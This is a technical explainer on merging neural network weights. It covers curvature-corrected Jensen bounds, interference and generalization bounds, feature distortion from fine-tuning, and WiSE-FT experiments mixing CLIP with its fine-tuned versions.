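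## Bounds for neural networks: curvature, and where the guarantees weaken

The loss of a neural network can curve downward between two good models, so the Jensen bound holds only with a correction. The correction grows with the squared distance between the models and with the strongest downward curvature between them. Other proofs based on different assumptions give similar error terms, which are small after short, gentle fine-tuning from shared weights. But developers can rarely compute these terms before merging, and most of the proofs cover only the tasks in the merge, not the other data on which forgetting happens.

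### Why the loss is not convex in the weights

Cross-entropy for one example is ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …) − s_y, where s₁, s₂, … are the network's scores for the possible answers and s_y is the score of the correct one. This loss is convex in the scores, because the logarithm term is convex and subtracting the linear term s_y keeps it so. But the scores are not linear in the weights, because a deep network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next, as the two-weight network from the background section does.

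The chain rule shows where downward curvature can come from. Take any direction in weight space, and let s_c′ and s_c″ be the first and second derivatives of the score for answer c along it. The curvature of the loss in that direction is

Var(s′) + Σ_c (p_c − y_c) s_c″,

where p_c is the probability the network gives answer c, y_c is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, and Var(s′) is the variance of the first derivatives when each answer counts in proportion to p_c. A variance is never negative, so all downward curvature comes from the sum. The sum vanishes if the scores are linear in the weights. It is also close to zero on examples that the network gets right with near certainty, because every p_c is then close to y_c. After successful fine-tuning this describes most of the fine-tuning data. On OOD data where the model makes confident mistakes the factors p_c − y_c stay large,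 so convexity tends to be a worse assumption where there is more forgetting.

Suppose the two-weight network answers a yes-or-no question whose correct answer is yes, and its score is the product of its weights. Its loss is ln(1 + e^(−w₁w₂)). The models (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have a score of 1 and a loss of 0.31. Their average is (0, 0), with a score of 0 and a loss of 0.69. If the loss were convex in the weights, the average's loss could not exceed 0.31.

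### A Jensen bound that allows some downward curvature

Suppose the curvature of the loss is never below −m anywhere between the ingredients. (For three models, "between" means inside the triangle they form.) Adding (m/2)‖θ‖² to the loss raises the curvature by m in every direction, which makes the sum convex. The Jensen bound for the sum reads

L(θ̄) + (m/2)‖θ̄‖² ≤ Σλ_i [L(θ_i) + (m/2)‖θ_i‖²].

The weighted average of the squared lengths ‖θ_i‖² exceeds ‖θ̄‖² by exactly Σλ_i‖θ_i − θ̄‖², in the same way that a variance equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Moving the squared lengths to one side therefore gives

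L(θ̄) ≤ Σλ_i L(θ_i) + (m/2) Σλ_i‖θ_i − θ̄‖².

In the yes-or-no example, the curvature along the line between the two models is lowest at the midpoint, where it is −½, so m = ½. The squared distance from each model to the average is 2. The correction is therefore ¼ · 2 = 0.5, and the bound is 0.81, which is above the true loss of 0.69.

For a mix of θ₀ and θ₁, the correction is (m/2)α(1 − α)‖τ‖². Let D be the OOD harm from full fine-tuning. Substituting the corrected bound into the rate of exchange shows that the mix undoes at least this share of the harm:

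(1 − α) · [1 − mα‖τ‖² / (2D)].

For a convex loss, the guarantee is the factor (1 − α). The bracket lowers it to allow for downward curvature. If m‖τ‖²/2 equals half the harm, an even mix is guaranteed to undo 37.5% of the harm instead of 50%. If m‖τ‖²/2 is twice the harm, the guarantee falls to zero. So the bound is weakest when a long task vector does little harm. On the fine-tuning task, the same correction has a plus sign, the gain replaces D, and the loss has its own value of m.

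A developer could estimate m by computing the OOD loss at many points between θ₀ and θ₁, but those measurements would already show the trade-off, so the bound would not be needed to predict it. The bound is useful for showing which quantities matter.

### Averaged weights as an approximation to averaged outputs

The Jensen bound always holds for averaged outputs, and it nearly holds for averaged weights too if the two kinds of average nearly agree. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a lemma about how nearly. Let Δ be the largest distance between any of M models and their average θ̄. Each model's output is

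f(θ_i) = f(θ̄) + ∇f(θ̄)·(θ_i − θ̄) + an error of order Δ².

Averaging over the models cancels the slope terms, so the averaged outputs differ from the output of the averaged weights by an amount of order Δ². The loss differs by an amount of the same order. In the two-weight network, the models with weights (6, 3) and (0, 5) had an average output of 9, while the averaged weights gave 12. If both models move halfway toward their average, to (4.5, 3.5) and (1.5, 4.5), their average output rises to 11.25, while the averaged weights still give 12. Halving the distance cuts the gap from 3 to 0.75, a quarter of its size.

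The lemma leads to a formula for OOD data. Consider M models trained for the same task in separate runs that differ at random, for example in the order of the data. For squared error, the expected error of their weight average on any test data is

bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) · covariance + an error of order Δ².

Bias is the error of the prediction averaged over all possible runs. Variance measures how much predictions differ between runs, and covariance measures how much two runs' predictions deviate in the same direction. Averaging can reduce only the part of the error that comes from variance, and only if the runs' predictions differ.

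Ramé and colleagues connect these terms to different kinds of OOD data. When test inputs look unlike the training inputs, as drawings do to a model trained on photographs, variance rises and averaging helps. Their proof that variance rises assumes a very wide network that behaves like a linear model. When the relation between inputs and labels changes instead, bias rises and averaging doesn't help. They confirmed this on coloured digits, with the relation between colour and label reversed between training and testing. The analysis explains gains on shifted versions of one task but doesn't cover the recovery of older abilities, because the pre-trained model is not among the models averaged.

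Their experiments also show how the approximation breaks. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image classifier pre-trained on ImageNet, on pictures of everyday objects in three styles and tested it on a fourth style, artistic images. Each row below gives results for a combination of 20 models.

| How the 20 runs differed | Weights averaged | Outputs averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Same initial final layer, similar training settings | 67.3% | 66.1% |
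| Different initial final layers, similar settings | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| Same initial final layer, very different settings | 56.6% | 64.3% |

With similar settings, a single model chosen on validation data scored 62.9%. In the second row, all the runs shared the pre-trained layers, and only the new final layer had different starting weights. This was enough to make weight averaging a disadvantage instead of an advantage. In the last row, learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to about 0.0003, and other settings also varied widely. Averaging the outputs also did worse because some of those settings were bad, but averaging the weights lost far more.

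In a separate test on pairs of models, Ramé and colleagues found that the two models' predictions differed more when their learning rates were further apart, which should help an average. But when the rates were too far apart, averaging the weights no longer approximated averaging the outputs. The method worked well when the models had a shared start and similar settings. Across five image collections, averaging the weights of 60 models gave 68.0% accuracy on unseen styles or sources, against 65.6% for single models.

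### The interference bound

With models fine-tuned on different tasks, the usual comparison is between the merged model and the specialist for each task. Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, bounds how much worse the merged model can be. The proof begins with the displacement from specialist k to the merged model θ₀ + Σλ_jτ_j:

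d_k = (λ_k − 1)τ_k + Σ_{j≠k} λ_jτ_j.

Part of the displacement exists because the merge does not apply the task's own vector at full strength, and the rest comes from the other tasks' vectors. Let H_k be the Hessian of task k's loss at θ_k. The squared length of d_k under this curvature, which Moayedikia writes as Ω_k, has three parts:

- overlap, ‖Σ_{j≠k} λ_jτ_j‖²_{H_k}, which is the effect of the other vectors alone
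- alignment, 2(λ_k − 1) τ_k·H_k(Σ_{j≠k} λ_jτ_j), which is positive if the other vectors oppose the task's own and λ_k is below one
- shrinkage, (λ_k − 1)²‖τ_k‖²_{H_k}, which is the effect of scaling down the task's own vector.

With a single task, only the shrinkage term remains, and half of it equals the ID loss that the quadratic formula gave for a mix with θ₀.

The task vectors (4, 2) and (−2, 4) from the background section show how the parts combine. The table gives Ω₁, the value for the first task, when both vectors have the same coefficient.

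| What task 1's loss depends on | Coefficient | Overlap | Alignment | Shrinkage | Ω₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights equally | ½ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Both weights equally | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| The first weight only | ½ | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| The first weight only | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The second weight only | ½ | 4 | −4 | 1 | 1 |
| The second weight only | 1 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The vectors are at right angles in every row, but for task 1 the even average is better in some rows and full-strength addition is better in others. Moayedikia uses a similar example to show that right angles are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good merge.

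For a general loss, expanding around θ_k gives

L_k(merged) − L_k(θ_k) ≤ ½Ω_k + ε‖d_k‖ + (ρ/6)‖d_k‖³.

Here ε is the size of the loss gradient at θ_k, which is zero only if fine-tuning reached a minimum, and ρ limits how fast the Hessian changes with distance. The gradient term matters most for tiny displacements and the cubic term for large ones. The proof does not assume convexity. It also allows coefficients that sum to more than one, so it covers task arithmetic as well as averages.

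If every loss is quadratic with its minimum at the specialist, both extra terms are zero and the excess loss is exactly ½Ω_k. The merged model's loss is then within a tolerance t of every specialist's if and only if no Ω_k exceeds 2t. For other losses, a small right-hand side still guarantees a small excess loss, but a large Ω_k does not prove a large one, because a cubic term of the opposite sign can cancel the ½Ω_k term.

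### How the interference bound did in tests

Moayedikia first tested the bound on logistic regression, a linear classifier, with three classes and 15 weights. Its Hessian can be computed exactly, and its loss is convex but not quadratic. In each of 40 cases, the experiment started from one task's specialist model and added the other task's vector at a scale of up to 2.

| Scale of the added vector | Median error of ½Ω_k | Full bound ÷ true excess loss (median) |
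|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.9% | 1.08 |
| 1 | 22% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 38% | 2.5 |

The curvature term ½Ω_k stayed within 10% of the true excess loss up to a median scale of 0.36. The full bound held in every case, but ½Ω_k alone was too low more often than too high, so it is an estimate and not a bound. These errors arose in a model where the Jensen bound holds exactly, so convexity does not make the quadratic formulas accurate at full strength.

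The next test used BERT-base, an early Google language model, fine-tuned on four language tasks. Moayedikia merged five pairs of the resulting models with four methods at two strengths, and repeated everything with three random seeds. The test replaced the Hessian with a running average of squared gradients that the training algorithm already keeps for each weight. The resulting estimate of Ω_k had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the observed rise in loss, where 1 would mean identical order. The plain squared distance ‖d_k‖², which ignores curvature, had a higher correlation of 0.39.

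Even the 0.30 correlation arose mostly because stronger merges did more damage. The correlation for Ω_k was 0.16 among half-strength merges and 0.04 among full-strength merges. In 73 of 240 evaluations, the merged model had a lower validation loss than the specialist, which is impossible under a quadratic model with its minimum at the specialist. The squared gradients may approximate the Hessian poorly, or the quadratic model may be wrong for BERT. Moayedikia acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate these explanations. For now, there is no evidence that this version of Ω_k is worth computing to rank possible merges.

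Moayedikia also tried to limit interference during fine-tuning, with the penalty (μ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²_S, where S estimates the curvature at θ₀. The penalty is zero at θ₀, so if training ends with a total no higher than it began, the task vector must satisfy

‖τ_k‖²_S ≤ (2/μ) · [L_k(θ₀) − L_k(θ_k)].

If each task's Hessian is at most a constant times S, this gives an upper bound on Ω_k. In logistic regression the bound held but was 17 to 220 times too high. A strong penalty also stops training short of the task's minimum, which makes the gradient term large. With penalties of about μ = 1 and above, the gradient term exceeded the curvature term. The best merged model with the penalty had a loss of 0.923 over both tasks, compared with 0.928 without it and 0.911 for joint training. The penalties in the BERT runs were too weak to change the task vectors noticeably, so the method remains untested on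 a transformer.

### Task vectors as accumulated gradients

Comparing merging with joint training also shows why short fine-tuning helps. If fine-tuning on each task k is a single gradient step from θ₀ with learning rate η, the task vector is −ηg_k, where g_k is the gradient of that task's loss at θ₀. Adding these vectors to θ₀ gives the same weights as one step of joint training on the sum of the losses, even if the losses aren't convex.

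After the first step the two procedures diverge, because joint training computes each task's gradient at weights that the other tasks have already moved. Expanding the gradients around θ₀ shows that after T steps the jointly trained weights differ from the merged weights, to leading order, by

½η²T(T − 1) · Σ_{j≠k} H_j g_k,

where H_j is now the Hessian of task j at θ₀. The product H_j g_k measures how task j's gradient changes when the weights move along task k's gradient, and separate fine-tuning leaves it out. Doubling the learning rate quadruples the difference, and for long runs so does doubling the number of steps.

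The agreement after one step also depends on using plain gradient descent. Adam, a common training algorithm for transformers, rescales the gradient separately for each weight, and its first step is close to η times the sign of each gradient entry. The sum of two gradients' signs is generally not the sign of their sum. Matching joint training also does not prevent forgetting, since a jointly trained model can lose abilities that none of its tasks use.

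### Bounds on test loss

The results so far compare losses on fixed data. A specialist trained on few examples may also do worse on new data from its own task, and two recent analyses account for this.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, examine how much the merged weights would change if someone replaced one training example. If the change is small, the merged model cannot depend heavily on particular examples, so its test loss should be close to its training loss. For coefficients that are non-negative and sum to one, they bound the expected squared change by

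16η² Σλ_iK_i (σ_i² + 3b_iζ_i²) / n_i.

Task i has n_i examples, and its model is trained for K_i steps on batches of b_i examples. The gradient noise for the task is σ_i², and ζ_i² limits how far the task's gradient can differ from the average gradient over all tasks. Another bound limits the gradient of the average loss at the merged model. To infer a low training loss from a small gradient, Li and colleagues assume that the gap between the training loss and its lowest possible value is at most a constant times the squared gradient norm. This assumption rules out points where the gradient is close to zero but the loss is high.

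They conclude that longer fine-tuning reduces the training error of the merged model but makes it less stable, so performance can rise and then fall. The argument has a gap, because their bound on the gradient sets the learning rate to √(N/K), where N is the number of tasks and K is the average number of steps per task. If every task takes K steps, putting that rate into the expression above cancels K, so the instability no longer grows with training. A term in the gradient bound, proportional to ζ²K, does grow. The overall bound therefore still gets worse with very long training, but because the tasks disagree, not because the model depends more on individual examples.

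Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on 20 image tasks for 1,000 to 4,000 steps, then merged random groups of them. For ResNet classifiers, the merged model's loss rose or fell steadily over that range, depending on the network. They interpret these results as opposite sides of the same trade-off, with a different best number of steps for each network. This is possible, but the results are weak evidence for a theory that allows a rise, a fall, or a fall followed by a rise.

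They also claim to prove that TIES, a method that deletes task-vector entries whose signs conflict with the majority, lowers the excess error. They treat the deletion as reducing ζ_i², but ζ_i² describes the gradients of the tasks' losses, which don't change when a task vector is edited. Even if ζ_i² did fall, that would lower only an upper bound on the excess error, not necessarily the error itself.

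*Model Merging via Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* uses a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the average test loss of weights drawn at random from a distribution. The bound depends on their average training loss and on the KL divergence of that distribution from a reference distribution that does not depend on the training data. The paper centres a Gaussian distribution Q_j on each specialist θ_j. If the reference distribution is a Gaussian centred on θ₀, and every weight has variance v in both, the KL divergence is ‖τ_j‖²/(2v). Longer task vectors τ_j therefore weaken the guarantee, although more training data offsets this.

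The merged object in this theorem is at first not a weight average. It picks specialist j with probability β_j and then draws weights near it. If task i makes up a share w_i of the test data, the expected loss is

Σ_j β_jL_j(Q_j) + Σ_iΣ_j w_iβ_j [L_i(Q_j) − L_j(Q_j)].

The double sum, which the paper calls cross-task heterogeneity, adds up how much worse each specialist does on other tasks than on its own. In the earlier regression example, the specialists failed only on each other's tasks. With equal shares and very narrow distributions, the double sum there is (50 + 200)/4 = 62.5, which is the entire expected loss. The averaged weights had a mean loss of 31.25.

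The theorem bounds the first sum and leaves the cross-task term as it is, so evaluating the bound requires data from every task. Extending the bound from random draws to a single averaged model also requires assuming, as the paper does, that the network is linearized.

### Do networks stay in the linear regime?

A network is in the linear regime if fine-tuning changes its weights so little that its outputs respond linearly. If ordinary fine-tuning stayed in this regime, the convex results would apply to it, and averaging weights would match averaging scores. However, the two averages differed by 1.2 points on ImageNet for the 72 CLIP models of Wortsman and colleagues, and by up to 7.7 points in the ResNet-50 results of Ramé and colleagues. The gaps are small when training settings are similar, so linearity can be a fair approximation, but it is not a basis for proof.

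Even if the network were linear, merging could still cause interference, as the regression example showed. Preventing it requires something closer to weight disentanglement, a property Moayedikia credits to Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues. This property requires the merged model to compute the same function as each specialist on that specialist's own data. In a linear network, adding task vectors at full strength achieves this only if the other tasks' vectors have no combined effect on the outputs for those data. Moayedikia's criterion is weaker because it requires only a similar loss, and different outputs can have similar losses.

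One could extend disentanglement to OOD data by requiring that no task vector change the outputs on inputs outside its own task. Merging would then cause no forgetting, but fine-tuning wouldn't either, because each fine-tuned model would match θ₀ exactly on those inputs. The smaller CLIP model that Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned lost an average of 15 points on ImageNet, so its task vectors did not meet this requirement.

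### What makes the error terms large

Models trained from random weights usually end up further apart than models fine-tuned from shared weights. For the same m, the distances that Neyshabur and colleagues measured would make the correction to the Jensen bound 21 times larger for models trained from random weights on clip-art images, but only 1.6 times larger on chest X-rays. Distance alone therefore probably doesn't explain why models trained from random weights average badly, and the loss must also curve downward more strongly between them.

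In task arithmetic, large coefficients can make the coefficient of θ₀ negative, and the corrected Jensen bound then fails for the same reason as the original. The interference bound remains valid, but the distances in it grow. For eight task vectors of equal length at right angles, the squared distance from the merged model to each specialist is 0.875 times the squared length of one vector when every coefficient is 1/8, and 7 times when every coefficient is 1. This increase makes the cubic term about 23 times larger.

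The constants m and ρ describe the worst point in a region, and sampling can miss it. In the logistic regression test, Moayedikia estimated ρ from the largest change in the Hessian over 60 points along each path. Such an estimate can be too low, so a bound that uses it is not strictly a guarantee. For a network with billions of weights, computing even one exact Hessian is infeasible.

Finally, the interference, stability and PAC-Bayes bounds all concern the merged tasks. For other data one can repeat the expansion, this time around θ₀. Write u for the total change Σλ_kτ_k, and let g, H and ρ now describe the OOD loss at and around θ₀. Then

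L_OOD(θ₀ + u) − L_OOD(θ₀) ≤ g·u + ½‖u‖²_H + (ρ/6)‖u‖³.

As with a single task vector, the sign of the first term determines whether small coefficients help or hurt. Raising all eight coefficients from 1/8 to 0.3 multiplies the three terms by 2.4, 5.8 and 13.8. Estimating g requires labelled examples of the ability, and anyone who has those can measure the merged model's loss on them directly.

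## Experiments with image classifiers: mixing one fine-tuned model with its pre-trained model

Developers can rarely compute the bounds for neural networks before a merge, so they have to measure the trade-off. For image classifiers, the measured trade-off is better than the simplest quadratic formulas suggest. An even mix of CLIP and a version fine-tuned on ImageNet was more accurate than either model, both on ImageNet and on average over five shifted versions of it. Undoing damage from fine-tuning cannot explain this result, because undoing all of it would only restore the pre-trained model's accuracy.

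### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probing in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Linear probing freezes the pre-trained layers, which turn an image into a list of numbers called features, and trains only a new output layer. The last row of the table shows their remedy, which trains the output layer first and then fine-tunes the whole network.

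| Method | Mean ID accuracy (6 datasets) | Mean OOD accuracy (10 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Three of the ten OOD datasets account for most of the gap between the first two rows. Linear probing led by about 18 points on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and by 24 on DomainNet, where the models were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Fine-tuning did better on the two OOD datasets that closely replicate the original data.

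Kumar and colleagues trace the damage to the new output layer, which usually starts with random or zero weights. They analyse a two-layer linear network whose output for an input x is v·Bx, where the matrix B computes the features and v is the output layer. For a training example with correct output y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

2(v·Bx − y) v xᵀ.

Each update therefore adds multiples of the training inputs to the rows of B. If an input u is orthogonal to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0 and its features Bu never change. But v adapts to the changed features of the training inputs, so it no longer suits the features of u.

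Suppose the correct output is 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and pre-training has produced exactly this feature, so B = (0.6, 0.8) and the best output weight is v = 1. All the training inputs lie along the first axis, and v starts at zero. Training B and v with very small steps keeps b₁² − v² at its initial value of 0.36, where b₁ is the first entry of B, and stops when v·b₁ = 0.6, at b₁ ≈ 0.90 and v ≈ 0.67. The model is then correct on every training input, but for the input (0, 1) it outputs 0.53 instead of 0.8. Linear probing keeps B fixed and reaches v = 1, so the output is correct along both axes.

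In this example, an even mix of the fine-tuned and linear-probed weights halves the error on the input (0, 1), leaving a quarter of the squared error, as in the quadratic formula. The squared error on (1, 0) rises from zero to only 0.0006.

Stopping early does not avoid the problem. Kumar and colleagues prove that at every moment of fine-tuning

√L_OOD ≥ √σ · [(cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε].

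Here w is the vector of coefficients of the correct function, k is the number of features, and σ is the mean squared size of the OOD inputs in the direction where they vary least. θ is the largest angle between the directions the features use and those in which the training data have no component. The error in the pre-trained features is at most ε, and φ² = |(v₀·v*)² − (v*·v*)²| measures how far the initial output layer v₀ is from the best one, v*. In the example, with σ = 1, the bound is 0.20 and the actual value after training is 0.27.

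The proof has two cases. If v stays far from v*, the model is wrong on inputs that the training data do not cover. If v moves close to v*, the features of the training inputs must also have changed a lot, and the model is wrong on those inputs. When the pre-trained features are poor, ε is large and the bound falls below zero, so it rules nothing out.

The bound is also zero when φ = 0, which is the reason to train the output layer first. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with perfect features, fine-tuning after this step causes no OOD error. They do not prove this for imperfect features, but in their experiments training the output layer first matched or beat plain fine-tuning on all ten OOD sets.

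The other tests mostly agree with the theory. Even with the learning rate and stopping point chosen using OOD test data, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing. With poorer pre-trained features, fine-tuning did better on OOD data in a test with unfamiliar kinds of animals, at 71% against 66%. The direct evidence for distortion is weaker. In the linear model, features in the untouched directions do not move at all, but on the same animal test fine-tuning moved the features of OOD images by 0.0167 on average, nearly as much as those of ID images (0.0188).

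A badly initialized output layer cannot be the whole cause of the lost accuracy on shifted data. CLIP can classify images without any fine-tuning, which is called zero-shot classification. It encodes a caption for every class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and chooses the caption that best matches the image. The encoded captions serve as the output layer. Wortsman and colleagues (2021) started fine-tuning from that layer, while Kumar and colleagues started from a random one. Both teams fine-tuned the same version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, and reached about 81 to 82% accuracy on ImageNet. On the four shifted sets that both used, the zero-shot model averages 59%, the model fine-tuned from the zero-shot layer 55%, and the model fine-tuned from a random layer 48%. Training settings differed between the studies, so the comparison is rough, but starting from the zero-shot layer seems to prevent more than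 half of the loss, though not all of it.

### WiSE-FT: an even mix of CLIP and its fine-tuned version

Wortsman and colleagues named their method WiSE-FT, for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. It fine-tunes all the weights, including the output layer, and then mixes them with the pre-trained weights as (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, where θ₀ is the pre-trained weights and θ₁ is the fine-tuned weights. The pre-trained model must already be able to do the task, because the mix at α = 0 is that model. Their main experiment used the larger CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, fine-tuned for ten passes through ImageNet.

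| Test set | Zero-shot (θ₀) | Fine-tuned (θ₁) | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.4% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

A classifier that improves on ImageNet usually improves on the shifted sets too, so a higher score under shift may reflect a better classifier rather than a more robust one. To separate the two, Wortsman and colleagues use effective robustness, a measure from Taori and colleagues. A model's effective robustness is its shifted accuracy minus the shifted accuracy typical of models trained only on ImageNet that have the same ImageNet accuracy. For example, if models trained only on ImageNet that score 80% on it typically score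 50% under shift, a model that scores 80% on ImageNet and 60% under shift has an effective robustness of 10 percentage points.

The even mix scores 8.3 points higher than the fine-tuned model on the shifted sets and only 0.6 points higher on ImageNet, so most of the difference is effective robustness. Compared with θ₀, the mix scores 10.2 points higher on ImageNet and 3.5 points higher on the shifted sets. If β rises by more than 3.5 points over that ImageNet range, the mix has less effective robustness than θ₀, even though it is more accurate on the shifted sets.

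Wortsman and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other pre-trained models. ALIGN and BASIC learned from images with captions, as CLIP did, and ViT-H/14 learned from JFT, a large image collection. Each cell gives the accuracy of the pre-trained model, the fine-tuned model and the even mix, in that order.

| Pre-trained model | ImageNet (%) | Mean of the shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3 / 81.3 / 81.7 | 58.1 / 53.8 / 63.0 |
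| ALIGN | 76.4 / 88.2 / 86.3 | 74.6 / 75.0 / 78.4 |
| ViT-H/14 | 72.9 / 85.4 / 82.9 | 65.3 / 69.8 / 72.1 |
| BASIC-M | 81.4 / 86.2 / 85.6 | 74.5 / 73.2 / 77.3 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 / 87.5 / 87.9 | 84.1 / 76.3 / 83.4 |

Under distribution shift, the even mix was more accurate than both the pre-trained and fine-tuned versions of every model except BASIC-L. On ImageNet, it beat the fine-tuned version for only two of the five models. Fine-tuning did not lower the average accuracy of ALIGN or ViT-H/14 under shift, and mixing still raised it by more than two points over the better of the two versions.

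Mixing can help even when the pre-trained model does poorly on the shifted task. On wildlife photographs from new locations, zero-shot CLIP had an F1 score (a measure that balances missed animals against false alarms) of 15.5, and the fine-tuned model had 39.9. An equal mix of their weights scored 46.1. On photographs from the original locations, the mix scored 55.8 and the fine-tuned model 52.1.

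### Accuracy along the line

Wortsman and colleagues found that, on ImageNet and all five shifted sets, the accuracy of the mix was never below (1 − α) times the accuracy of θ₀ plus α times that of θ₁. This is the accuracy version of the Jensen bound, and even a convex loss would not guarantee it. They also found, on all six sets, some α at which the mix was at least as accurate as both θ₀ and θ₁.

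The second observation conflicts with the simplest quadratic prediction, which assumes that θ₀ is the best point on the line for OOD data and θ₁ the best for ID data. Under those assumptions the mix keeps 2α − α² of the ID gain and α² of the OOD harm. The table applies these shares to the accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, which is only a stand-in for the loss. (The detailed results for this experiment put θ₀ at 73.3% under shift.)

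| α | ImageNet, predicted | ImageNet, measured | Shifted mean, predicted | Shifted mean, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80.1% | 83.2% | 73.1% | 76.7% |
| 0.5 | 83.8% | 86.8% | 72.1% | 76.9% |
| 0.8 | 85.8% | 86.9% | 70.3% | 73.3% |

The prediction is too low everywhere. Under shift it cannot exceed 73.3%, the accuracy if all the damage from fine-tuning were undone. Accuracy on the shifted sets can reach 76.9% only if it rises when the weights first move away from θ₀, so θ₀ cannot be the best point for those data.

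Allowing a slope at θ₀ almost completely corrects the shifted prediction. A parabola through the measured values at α = 0, 0.5 and 1 stays within 0.6 points of the measurements at all 21 values of α that Wortsman and colleagues tested. It peaks at 77.1% at α = 0.40, and the measured peak is 77.4% at α = 0.35. This is the case mentioned earlier in which the best α is below one half. The endpoints alone would have shown only a loss of almost five points.

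The assumption that θ₁ is the best point fails on ImageNet. Accuracy peaked at 87.1% for α between 0.60 and 0.70, as we would expect if fine-tuning had gone past the best weights for new images from the same source. Wortsman and colleagues found the same pattern on six other image tasks, where an even mix was 0.7 to 2.8 points more accurate than the fine-tuned model. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the even mix halved the error from 1.4% to 0.7%.

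Results from two tests with video frames were closer to a simple recovery. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only the output layer and measured accuracy on single frames. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 66.5% on one set and from 95.9% to 86.5% on the other. The even mix recovered 79% and 96% of these losses, compared with a quadratic prediction of 75%, and it was no more accurate than θ₀ on either set.

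### Learning rates and penalties on distance

Wortsman and colleagues tried fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/16 less aggressively, but none of the training settings they varied matched the best results from varying α, which requires no retraining. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3·10⁻⁵ increased accuracy by 5 points on ImageNet but reduced it by 8 points under distribution shift. Such losses often could not be predicted from ImageNet accuracy. Two runs of ten passes with learning rates of 3·10⁻⁶ and 3·10⁻⁵ differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points under shift.

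They also tried an L2 penalty toward θ₀, which adds λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the fine-tuning loss. The penalty is a close relative of mixing. If the ID loss is quadratic with its minimum at θ₁, and has curvature h in some direction, the penalized solution keeps a share

h / (h + 2λ)

of the task vector in that direction. With λ = 0.5, it keeps 91% where the curvature is 10 and 50% where the curvature is 1. A mix keeps the same share α in every direction. The two methods coincide if the ID loss curves equally in all directions.

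For a quadratic ID loss, the penalized solution is as close to θ₀ as any weights with the same ID loss can be. So if OOD harm grew simply with distance from θ₀, the penalty would do at least as well as mixing. In the experiment it did worse, and no value of λ reached the curve that the mixes trace out. Either plain distance is a poor guide to OOD harm, or the quadratic picture fails for the penalized training run. (The published comparison is a plot, so the size of the difference is hard to state.)

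The only alternative that reached the curve was another kind of weight averaging, an exponential moving average. At each training step, this method multiplies the old average by a number β slightly below one and adds 1 − β times the new weights. If the average starts at the pre-trained weights θ₀, then θ₀ still has the coefficient β^T after T steps, so the result is already a mix with the pre-trained model. Wortsman and colleagues found that changing β moved the result along the same curve as changing α.

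### Why a mix can beat both of its ingredients

Wortsman and colleagues suggest that the two models make complementary errors. They counted how often two models disagreed and one was right, and found this more common between zero-shot CLIP and its fine-tuned version than between two classifiers trained on different halves of ImageNet. They compared models in which only the output layer had changed.

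Disagreement helps only if the mix tends to match the prediction of the model that is right. Wortsman and colleagues propose that the models' relative confidence produces this tendency. They measured confidence by the gap between a model's highest and second-highest scores. The fine-tuned model had the larger gap on ImageNet, and the zero-shot model had the larger gap under distribution shift. When the two disagreed, the mix followed the zero-shot model more often on every shifted set except ImageNet-V2. The evidence for this explanation also comes from models with retrained output layers.

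An experiment that averaged the outputs of zero-shot CLIP and an unrelated classifier, which had its own architecture and training, supports the idea of complementary errors more directly. The classifier alone scored 86.5% on ImageNet and 62.3% under shift. The equal-weight average scored 86.2% on ImageNet and 75.9% under shift, where zero-shot CLIP scored 73.4%. The classifier was not fine-tuned from CLIP, so the average could not have gained by undoing damage from fine-tuning. Combining two different predictors can evidently do better under shift than either one alone, and part of WiSE-FT's gain probably comes from this.

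Picking the better of the two models' answers cannot explain every case. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) sorted test images by whether the pre-trained model, the fine-tuned model and the mix classified them correctly. On all five shifted test sets, the mix was right on a substantial share of images that both original models got wrong. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, this share was larger than the mix's gain in accuracy over the better of the two models.

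They explain these cases with spurious features, which appear with a class in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Suppose that in the training images cows always stand on grass and camels always have brown fur. One model uses shape and background, and the other uses shape and fur. For a brown dog on grass, the first model gives dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and the second gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6, so both are wrong. Averaging the scores gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the prediction is correctly dog. This works because both models give dog the same score based on shape, while the grass raises the cow score in only one model and the fur raises the camel score in only the other.

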